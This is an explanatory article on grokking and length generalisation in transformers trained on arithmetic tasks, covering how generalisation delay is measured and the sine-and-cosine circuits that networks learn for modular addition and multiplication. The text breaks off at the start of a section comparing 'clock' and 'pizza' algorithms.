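# Grokking and length generalisation in transformers as testbeds for learning dynamics

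## What are grokking and length generalisation?

Grokking and length generalisation are two behaviours of neural networks that researchers study to understand how networks learn rules from examples. A network that groks gets its training examples right early, keeps failing on examples outside the training set, and only much later gets those right too. Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than any in training, such as adding 20-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 10 digits. Most experiments use small networks and arithmetic, because small networks take little compute to train and every arithmetic problem has one right answer.

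### Some vocabulary

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the sequence is "5 + 4 =", the correct next token is "9".

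Training changes the weights so that the right answers become more probable. The loss measures the network's error. It is high when the right answer gets little probability and close to zero when it gets nearly all of it. An optimiser, commonly Adam or its variant AdamW, is the procedure that calculates from the loss how to change each weight. Each round of changes is called a step and usually uses a small batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Accuracy, a cruder measure than loss, is the share of problems for which the network's most probable answer is the right one.

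Researchers keep part of the data out of training and use it only for testing. Many papers call this held-out data validation or test data. A network has overfitted if its accuracy is high on the training data but low on the held-out data. Its weights are a memorising solution, which fits the training examples without computing the rule behind them. Weights that compute the rule, and so are also right on unseen examples, are a generalising solution. When a network overfits, its loss normally keeps falling on the training data but starts to rise on the held-out data. Engineers typically stop training at that point, as Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) explains.

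Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if its size keeps lowering the loss. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, and repeating a run with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

### A table with gaps

Modular arithmetic works on the integers from 0 to p−1, and replaces every result by its remainder after division by p. With p = 7, the sum 5 + 4 comes to 9, and 9 leaves a remainder of 2, so 5 + 4 = 2 (mod 7). Clocks do the same with 12. Because there are only p numbers, all the sums fit in a table with p rows and p columns, and an experimenter can make a training set by picking cells at random and hiding the rest. Below is the whole of addition modulo 7, with 25 cells for training and 24 held out:

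| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | ? | ? | ? | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | ? | 5 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 6 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | ? | ? | 6 | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | ? | 5 | 6 | ? | ? | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 5 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | ? | 4 |
| **6** | ? | 0 | ? | ? | 3 | ? | ? |

A person who recognises addition can fill in all 24 question marks, but a network that has only stored the 25 visible cells has no basis for predicting them.

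The network's position is harder than the reader's, because it receives each number as a separate token with no internal structure. Nothing in the input indicates that 5 lies between 4 and 6, or that the symbols are numbers at all. Two operations that differ only in how their symbols are labelled are therefore the same problem for a network that starts from bare symbols. Multiplication modulo 7, leaving out zero, and addition modulo 6 are one such pair. The powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from the zeroth, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. This list contains every nonzero number once, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their positions in the list, counted from zero, modulo 6. For 2 × 6, the positions are 2 and 3, which add to 5, and the number at position 5 is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

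### The discovery

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a model needs in training before it can add any two numbers, and according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), they left some runs going for days instead of hours. According to Quanta Magazine, Alethea Power, who led the team, said at a conference in 2022 that a colleague had gone on holiday and forgotten to stop the training. When the team looked again, the network correctly answered sums it had not seen in training. They called this grokking, after Robert Heinlein's science-fiction word for understanding something so completely that one becomes part of it.

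Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) first presented the result in *Grokking*, at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A public version with the same title followed in January 2022 (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) and used twelve operations. Nine were modular, all with p = 97: addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials such as x² + y². (Dividing x by y here means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 3/5 is 2 modulo 7, because 2 × 5 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.) The other three combined permutations of five objects. The network was a two-layer transformer with a width of 128, meaning that it represents each token with 128 numbers. It had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that turn tokens into numbers and back.

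Their best-known run trained this network on half of the division table. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until step 100,000 and matched the training accuracy only near step 1,000,000. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again, so the usual rule for when to stop training would have ended the run within its first 1,000 steps.

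This run is an extreme case, chosen to show how late generalisation can start. The team used Adam without weight decay and allowed ten times the usual number of steps, whereas most of their other runs had weight decay and a limit of 100,000 steps. The delay also depended on the amount of training data. It was typically long when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise within the step limit. With more of the table in the training set, accuracy on the training and held-out parts rose closer together.

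Power and colleagues measured how strongly the time to generalise depends on the amount of training data, using the table for composing two permutations of five objects, which has 14,400 cells. With between 25% and 30% of the cells in training, removing a further 1% of the table raised the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40% to 50%. Five such cuts, from 30% to 25%, together make that time roughly five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training data barely changed, and if anything shrank, as one would expect with fewer cells to store.

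On the same permutation task, weight decay more than halved the amount of training data the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes the team tried, which included added noise and different learning rates (the size of each step). Weight decay cannot be necessary, because the division run generalised without it. There are several competing explanations for why shrinking the weights would favour the rule over the stored answers.

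Grokking doesn't always happen. On x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), the network fitted its training data but failed to generalise within the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table. So an observer can't tell from perfect training accuracy alone whether a network will generalise in another hundred thousand steps or never.

### How to measure the delay

"Long after" is too vague for comparing experiments, so researchers turn it into a number. The generalisation delay is the first epoch (or step) at which held-out accuracy reaches a chosen threshold, minus the first at which training accuracy reaches its own threshold. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, write it as

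$$\Delta E = \max\{0,\; E_{\text{held-out}} - E_{\text{train}}\}$$

with 99% as the threshold for training accuracy and 98% for held-out accuracy. They set the second a little lower because some of their runs sat above 98% for many epochs before catching up with the training accuracy, and they did not want to count that as grokking. A delay of zero means that the network generalised as soon as it fitted the data, or sooner. The thresholds depend on the task. For a test of English grammar with two possible answers per question, where guessing already scores 50%, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses 80% on both sides.

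In a replication, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) used 1,882 of the 9,409 cells in the table for addition modulo 97 for training and held out the other 7,527. Their example network, a simpler kind than a transformer, fitted the training cells by step 1,000 but didn't pass 99% accuracy on the held-out cells until step 33,000. In between, held-out accuracy hovered around 19.9%. They describe that as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would score about 1%. The higher accuracy is probably due to symmetry. The network first adds together its internal representations of the two numbers, so 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 are the same input to it. With a fifth of the table in training, about a fifth of the held-out cells have their mirror image there. Held-out accuracy can therefore be well above chance before a network has learned anything about addition beyond the fact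 that order doesn't matter.

The delay depends heavily on the random seed. When Manir and Rupa trained this kind of network with five seeds, four runs had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised after 400,000. Their mean of 72,000 covers only the four successful runs, and the slowest accounts for most of it. Song and Ye instead report the smallest delay among ten seeds, because they want to know when every run groks. By that convention, the figure for Manir and Rupa's four successful runs would be 20,000 steps. Comparing delays also requires checking whether they are measured in steps or epochs. Manir and Rupa use the entire training set at every step, so a step and an epoch are the same. In the default set-up of Power and colleagues, with batches of 512, an epoch on half the division table takes about nine steps.

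### Longer inputs than in training

To test length generalisation, experimenters train a network on short problems and test it on longer ones. For example, they might train on sums of up to 10 digits and test on sums of 20 digits. The long problems are out-of-distribution, meaning that the training data did not cover problems of that kind. Experimenters usually measure exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. This standard is strict for long answers, because a network that gets each digit right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets a whole 20-digit answer right only about 36% of the time.

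Early results on length generalisation were poor. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) took four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model trained on ordinary text, with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them (trained them further) on two tasks. One was parity, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones, and the other was following a short program, line by line, that sets variables to true or false. Accuracy was perfect or close to it on programs of 3 to 8 steps, the lengths used in training. It fell quickly on longer programs of up to 19 steps, and the largest model did hardly better than the smallest. On parity, runs that differed only in settings such as the learning rate could reach about the same loss on the training lengths but behave very differently on longer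 strings.

The number of dependent steps in a program mattered more for length generalisation than the amount of text. With a more varied set of programs, the models handled more lines than in training, provided that the longest chain of lines depending on one another stayed within the training range.

Anil and colleagues also had models write out intermediate steps as tokens before answering, a form of chain of thought they call a scratchpad. Models fine-tuned on such worked solutions still failed on longer problems. Prompting a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA with a few short worked examples, without fine-tuning, helped a great deal. On parity retold as a story about coin flips, its accuracy was well above chance for up to 20 flips.

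The 2022 fine-tuning results don't rule out a late improvement on longer inputs, because the runs stopped once accuracy at the training lengths had settled, after 20,000 steps for parity and 18,000 for the programs. Stopping at that point in the division run would have been far too soon to see any generalisation.

Later experiments on addition found the same weakness in plain transformers. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on addition with reversed digits failed beyond the training length. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), which trains on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and tests on 20 to 60, describes ordinary transformers as struggling unless the input contains index hints, extra tokens that mark which digits belong together. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), which surveys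 such methods, reports that special data formats and better position encodings have brought arithmetic transformers to two or three times their training length, with high but imperfect exact-match accuracy. Scores also depend on the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trains on sums of up to length 35, tests at length 40, and needs hundreds of seeds to chart how widely the scores vary.

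### Inside the table and outside the range

Both tests use problems that were absent from training, but they depart from the training data in different ways. In the grokking experiments, the held-out cells are a random sample of the same finite table. When half of the table for addition modulo 97 is used for training, each of the 97 numbers appears there about 48 times on each side of the plus sign, so a held-out cell is a new pairing of two familiar symbols. The table has only 9,409 cells, so the network can be tested on the whole task. In the length generalisation experiments, a network trained on sums of up to 10 digits meets ten new digit places in a 20-digit sum, and no test can cover every length because sums can always be longer.

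One of the parity experiments by Anil and colleagues shows that a network can generalise within the range of its training data and still fail outside it. They fixed the length of every string at 30 bits and trained only on strings with 10 to 20 ones. The network was always right on strings within that range, but did no better than chance on strings with fewer or more ones. They suggest that the network counts the ones and has learned separately, for each count, whether it is odd or even. Of the billion or so possible 30-bit strings, this method handles any whose count appeared in training, but it gives no answer for a string with 21 ones.

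## Why study learning with arithmetic tasks?

An arithmetic training set comes from a short program, so the experimenter knows everything in it. Anil and colleagues could link their parity network's errors to counts missing from its training data because they had chosen every string in that data. Linking a large language model's behaviour to its training data is much harder. The model may answer a question correctly because it has learned a rule or because the answer was in its training text, and few people can search all of that text.

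### What arithmetic makes possible

The program that generates the questions also supplies the correct answers. In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) generated two million training questions for each type of problem in a dataset of mostly school mathematics. They used a program because questions from people are hard to gather and check in bulk. For most types, the program picks the answer first and works backwards to a question, which avoids questions that are trivial or impossibly hard. Using a program also limits contamination, the leaking of test questions into the training data. Each generated question had at most a one in 100 million chance of matching any particular test question, so at most 2% of the test questions could have appeared among the two million used for training.

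Even a model trained on a great deal of text is less likely to have already seen a test problem if the numbers in it are long. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that integers of 15 digits or more almost never appear in print.

Arithmetic also has standard methods that researchers can compare with the one a network learns. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers with about 10.6 million parameters to add four numbers of up to three digits, and tracked the errors in each digit of the answer during training. People start with the units, because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. The networks learned the digits in the opposite order, from thousands to units, even when the answers were written units first. A likely reason is that the hundreds digit of an input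 gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum, whereas no single input digit gives any about the sum's lower digits.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether learning the lower digits depends on learning the thousands digit. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3, the networks failed to learn any of the other three. The random digits might have disrupted training, so they also trained networks on correct answers but left errors on the thousands digit out of the loss. The other digits were still wrong about 90% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Such a test would be hard to design for summarising a news article, because that task has no agreed list of steps.

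A modular addition table is small enough to test a model on every sum left out of training, so the test accuracy has no sampling error. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 and tested it on all the others. In ordinary multiplication, a random sample can miss unusual failures. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, studied a recurrent network, which applies the same computation repeatedly to an internal state. It was nearly perfect at multiplying decimal numbers of up to 100 digits, and it got 2 × 2 right, but it could fail when both 2s had a long row of zeros in front of them, a problem that a random test would almost never include.

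Experimenters can adjust the difficulty too:

- **Modulus.** With a modulus of 100, only the last two digits of each number matter. With 101, they all do.
- **Number base.** Neural GPUs had learned multiplication in binary before Price and colleagues got them to learn it in decimal.
- **Operation.** Power and colleagues found that operations in which order doesn't matter, such as x + y, tend to need less training data than close relatives in which it does, such as x − y.

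Finally, the experiments need little computing time. Power and colleagues recommended their tasks partly because others can reproduce the results quickly on a single graphics processor. If a training step takes five milliseconds, 100,000 steps take about eight minutes, and the million steps of their division run take under an hour and a half. When runs are this short, researchers can train many networks and measure how much a result depends on chance. For each result in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained 729 networks with different seeds and settings. Usually only a few of them worked on 2,000-bit numbers, although a significant fraction worked on 200-bit numbers. Someone who trained only one network would probably have concluded that the design didn't work on 2,000-bit numbers.

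### From testing ability to studying training

The 1985 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the error, reported that addition was the one task that reliably left the network stuck. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) quote that remark in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* and note that researchers were still working on the task almost four decades later.

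For most of that time, researchers used arithmetic to find out what a given design could learn. In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, Joulin and Mikolov (2015) looked for the simplest sequences that standard recurrent networks fail to learn. They hoped these failures would suggest better designs, as parity had helped motivate networks with more layers. One task was a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on runs shorter than 20, a plain recurrent network was right on 25% of the lengths up to 60. A network with an added stack, a memory that returns the last item stored first, was right on all of them. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, also managed this task but did less well on some harder ones. Joulin and Mikolov also tested the stack network on binary addition.

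Kaiser and Sutskever's best Neural GPUs, trained on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, made no errors when tested on addition and multiplication with up to 2,000 bits. The best of 729 stack networks got 88% of 100-bit sums entirely right but none of the 200-bit sums. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, then modified the Neural GPU so that every trained network handled inputs 100 times longer than in training, with an error below 1%. So some networks could extend arithmetic to far longer inputs before transformers became common, but they had been designed for learning algorithms.

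Saxton and colleagues preferred general-purpose designs. Their transformer answered 76% of questions correctly when the test resembled the training data, and 50% when the test went beyond it, for example with larger numbers or more of them. The recurrent networks they tried scored at most 58% and 43%. The transformer scored at least 90% on questions that only added and subtracted, or only multiplied and divided. It scored about 50% when questions mixed all four operations with brackets, so the team suspected that it relied on shallow tricks instead of working out intermediate values. It got 14 of 40 questions right from British exams for 16-year-olds, equivalent to a grade E. It was also sensitive to punctuation. One trained model correctly answered 68 to "Calculate 17 * 4." but answered 69 without the full stop.

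Nogueira and colleagues showed that a transformer's accuracy at addition can depend heavily on how the numbers are written. They fine-tuned T5, a pretrained Google language model, on sets of 1,000 additions. With ordinary decimal numbers, the 220-million-parameter version got no additions right at five digits or more. One possible reason is that the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, might split 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2. When they wrote the place value next to each digit, accuracy was close to 100% for up to 15 digits. With enough training data, every format reached at least 97% accuracy. But even models with 3 billion parameters couldn't add numbers longer than those in training, whichever format was used.

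Power and colleagues noted that earlier work on such tasks usually allowed unlimited training data and often tested longer inputs. They instead restricted the data and watched how generalisation developed during training, looking for behaviour that would not depend on the network's design. Nanda and colleagues later worked out the computation inside a network that had grokked modular addition, then traced how that computation formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this work alongside early studies of language models in its history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks.

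Researchers continued to study how well transformers can do arithmetic, especially on problems longer than those in training. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, call arithmetic tasks "manageable and intriguing test beds" for this length generalisation. They want to know whether a transformer has learned the procedure or a shortcut that works only at the training lengths.

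### How toy training differs from pretraining

Researchers often call these small, artificial experiments "toy" experiments. Large language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The table compares pretraining with the main modular-addition run by Nanda and colleagues and the ordinary addition runs by Jelassi and colleagues. The pretraining column shows typical practice, which varies between developers.

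| | Grokking: Nanda and colleagues | Longer inputs: Jelassi and colleagues | Language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Addition modulo 113 | Adding numbers of up to 5 digits | Many tasks at once, through predicting text |
| **Correct output** | Fixed by an exact rule | Fixed by an exact rule | Often several reasonable continuations, and the text contains errors |
| **Training data** | About 3,830 sums | 5,000 first numbers, paired with newly drawn second numbers | Trillions of tokens |
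| **Repetition** | The same sums 40,000 times | 15,000 epochs, but with new second numbers | Most text once or a few times |
| **Weight decay** | 1 | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Commonly about 0.1 |
| **Data used per step** | All of it | 32 sums | A tiny share, though often millions of tokens |
| **Parameters** | About 227,000, judging by the layer sizes | Millions | Billions |

The grokking run is the furthest from pretraining in most rows. Its weight decay is particularly strong. At the learning rate Nanda and colleagues used, 0.001, a weight decay of 1 shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step, so a weight that nothing else acted on would halve in about 700 steps. With a weight decay of 0.1 at the same learning rate, halving would take about 7,000 steps.

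The length experiments vary, and some are closer to pretraining than the grokking run is. Cho and colleagues' main network had about 63 million parameters and was trained on 500,000 examples without weight decay. We therefore can't assume that a result about how weight decay affects grokking also applies to length generalisation, even though both fields use addition.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) gives 7 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens as an example of the scale at which complex skills emerge. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so such a model needs about 700 million times as many operations as a default run by Power and colleagues. The difference in time and money is smaller, because tiny networks leave much of a processor idle.

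### Fruit flies or artefacts?

Biologists use fruit flies as a model organism for genetics because they breed quickly and are simple enough to study in detail. The argument for toy arithmetic is similar, in that a network small enough to understand completely can reveal mechanisms to look for in larger ones. Nanda and colleagues give the best support for this. They checked their account of the network by deleting parts of its computation and measuring the effect on the loss, and they found gradual changes inside it well before test accuracy jumped. They also acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

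*Physics of Language Models* adds a practical argument for toy tasks. Most academic groups can't train at the scale of the big developers, so their realistic alternative to a toy task is a smaller language model, with perhaps 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Models of that size do no better than guessing on even the simplest questions that require combining two facts, so they are poor subjects for comparing how well different designs reason. Much smaller models can learn skills of this kind when they have unlimited clean artificial data.

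The main objection is that the experimenters' settings create the phenomenon, and there is good evidence that this is true of grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting), and the gap between training and test loss disappeared with enough training data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of algorithmic data where it was first seen. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and induced it on algorithmic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs.

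These results make it risky to assume that a long delay is a normal part of training. Grokking is still useful for research because researchers can switch the delay on and off, which is a good way to find its causes. The results also show that the delay isn't limited to arithmetic or transformers. Researchers need evidence from language models themselves to tell whether its causes matter in pretraining, where the settings are so different.

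The objection is much weaker for length generalisation. Jelassi and colleagues used mild weight decay and kept drawing new second numbers for the sums, yet their transformers with standard position encodings scored at most 3.1% on six-digit sums after training on five digits. The pretrained models of Nogueira and colleagues also failed on longer numbers, so strong weight decay and repeated training on a tiny dataset can't explain both results.

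Toy tasks can still be misleading guides for choosing between methods. *CoPE* (2026), a paper on how language models encode position in long texts, reports that all the methods it compared were almost perfect on some artificial recall tests of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, but differed significantly on realistic tasks. Those tests measured retrieval, not arithmetic, but an addition benchmark on which every method scores 100% would be equally unhelpful.

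## What does a network compute after it has grokked modular arithmetic?

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered adds numbers modulo 113 by treating them as angles. Its weights contain sines and cosines of the two inputs, which it combines using trigonometric identities. Later studies found closely related circuits (parts of a network that carry out an identifiable step of a computation) in other networks and for modular multiplication. Researchers disagree about how much these circuits have in common, and nobody has worked out the circuits for some harder modular tasks.

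### Adding angles

The numbers from 0 to p−1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that the number a sits a/p of a full turn from the start. Adding b means moving on by another b/p of a turn. Because a full turn leads back to the start, the final position gives the sum modulo p. With p = 7, the number 5 sits at 5/7 of a turn, and adding 4 moves it on by 4/7. The total is 9/7 of a turn, which is the same position as 2/7, so the answer is 2.

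The numbers can also go round the circle in larger steps. At frequency k, the number a sits at ka/p of a turn, so with p = 7 and k = 2, consecutive numbers are two sevenths of a turn apart. Addition still works, because p steps always make a whole number of turns.

The network doesn't store angles directly. For each token it learns an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and Nanda and colleagues found that these lists contain the coordinates of points on such circles: cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/p. Adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles. For that, the network needs two identities. With x for the angle wₖa and y for the angle wₖb, they are

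$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

Both identities multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. In a one-layer transformer, two parts can do this. The attention layer moves information from one token to another, and 512 neurons then process the result. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU. The network finally gives every possible answer c a score, known as a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest score:

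$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Here αₖ is the weight of frequency k. When c is the right answer, a+b−c is a multiple of p, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. Below are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7, with all weights equal to 1:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency 1** | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
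| **Frequency 2** | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| **Frequency 3** | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| **Total** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, at 1, but the wrong answer 3 scores 0.62. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5. Using several frequencies helps because a wrong answer that is near the right one on one frequency's circle is usually far from it on another's.

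Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is large. With p = 113 and frequency 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer eight away scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one on the circle and scores −0.99. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and that wrong answer about 1.4. The wider gap lets the network put nearly all the probability on the right answer.

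McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies picked at random are enough for a modulus of 113 to give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. For a modulus of one million, 12 frequencies are enough.

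### The evidence from one network

Nanda and colleagues analysed the network with the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. A modulus of 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies. Only six were strong in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each of these five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 possible answers for each of 12,769 sums). Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. For each of these neurons, a formula using only sines and cosines at that frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variance in its output.

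A good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on these waves to get its answers, so the team removed or replaced parts of the computation (ablation) and measured the loss again. Before ablation, the trained network's loss was about 0.00000024.

| Change to the trained network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with the fitted formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that depend on a+b | Falls by 77% |
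| Remove any one of the five key frequencies from the scores | Rises sharply |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neuron outputs that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten combinations | Rises to 5.27 |

In the last row, removing the ten combinations raised the network's loss above 4.73, the loss it would have if it gave all 113 answers the same probability. The improvements are less impressive than they look, because the loss was already tiny and accuracy could not rise any further. Still, they show that the network did not need anything outside the key frequencies.

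These tests are less conclusive about how the network multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b. The team's analysis suggests that much of this multiplication happens in the attention layer, which has four parts called heads. Each head controls how much information it takes from each token. In two of the heads, both the amount taken and the information itself follow waves of the same frequency, so their product contains the terms the identities require.

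The team found broadly the same results in transformers with other prime moduli, numbers of layers and amounts of training data. An image-generating network may use the same identities. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network that learned to produce a picture of the sum from pictures of the two numbers also grokked, and that it combined periodic features in the same way.

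### Multiplication as addition

Multiplication modulo a prime can use the same method if the numbers are relabelled. Modulo 7, each nonzero number's new label is its exponent as a power of 3, called its discrete logarithm. The numbers 5 and 4 happen to have the logarithms 5 and 4, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. This gives the right answer, because 3³ = 27 and 5 × 4 = 20 both leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. A network could therefore multiply by arranging the numbers around its circles in order of their logarithms and then adding angles. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that the same relabelling works for the 112 nonzero numbers modulo 113.

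In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on various operations modulo 97 and reported that multiplication used all frequencies about equally, which seemed to show that networks did something else. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from June 2026, that this result was an effect of the analysis. A smooth wave over the logarithms looks like noise when the numbers are in their usual order.

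Nguyen trained a transformer like Nanda and colleagues', with the same settings, on 3,763 of the 12,544 products of nonzero numbers modulo 113. It fitted its training data by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, after which it got every held-out product right. With the numbers in their usual order, no frequency stood out in the embeddings, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out (2, 8, 47 and 56) and 496 neurons exceeded 85%.

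An experiment by Furuta and colleagues also supports the idea that multiplication uses the same computation as addition, on relabelled numbers. They took a transformer that had grokked addition, froze its middle layers, and trained new embeddings and output weights for multiplication. With small training sets, the frozen layers made the network grok sooner, as did layers transferred from multiplication to addition. Reusing frozen embeddings from one task in the other made learning harder.

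Nguyen found similar circuits for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. The paper calls the mechanism universal, although for modulus 113 it appeared with only about 80% of the seeds. Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence for this circuit is weaker than the evidence for the addition circuit. A good test would be to remove frequency 47. Of the four key frequencies, only 47 distinguishes two logarithms that are 56 apart, because 2, 8 and 56 give the same values for both. If the account is right, a network without frequency 47 should be unable to distinguish an answer x from 113−x.

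### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve modular addition without any training. The network has two layers of weights and no attention, and its neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron receives a wave in the first number n plus a wave in the second number m:

$$\cos(w_k n + \varphi_1) + \cos(w_k m + \varphi_2)$$

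The offsets φ₁ and φ₂, called phases, shift the waves sideways. Squaring the sum multiplies the two cosines together, as the trigonometric identities require, and their product contains a wave in n+m. The output layer adds a third wave, over the possible answers, with phase φ₃. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every neuron, the waves in n+m all line up at the right answer. The unwanted waves have random phases and mostly cancel, and they cancel better with more neurons.

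Training produces nearly the same solution. Gromov trained such networks with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. They grokked, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was close to zero in most neurons. The formula also covers any operation that adds a function of n to a function of m modulo p, such as n² + m². Gromov's networks could also learn multiplication, but Gromov had no formula for it. Discrete logarithms turn multiplication into addition, but modulo p−1 instead of p, so the formula doesn't apply. According to Nguyen, Doshi and colleagues found a formula for multiplication in 2024 that contains discrete logarithms.

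*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to find waves just because they can represent modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why it does in two-layer networks. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts out strongest and with the best-matched phases grows exponentially faster than the rest, so the frequency each neuron ends up with depends on its random starting weights. In the main experiment, with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the phases spread evenly around the circle, so the errors cancel in something like a majority vote. The proof covers the early part of training with squaring neurons, whereas the main experiment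 used ReLU and trained on the whole addition table.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied ReLU networks whose input weights were closer to square waves than to smooth ones. The phases of these waves followed Gromov's rule even when the training data had so many wrong labels that the network couldn't generalise. An idealised network built from the phases of one such network got 95.8% of sums right, compared with 0.40% for the original. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. That conclusion seems a little strong, because the researchers took only the phases from the trained network and supplied the clean waves themselves.

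### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Clock and the Pizza* whether networks trained on the same sums always learn the same algorithm. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed to give every token equal weight, so it couldn't multiply one input by another. After training on addition modulo 59, both networks placed the numbers on circles.

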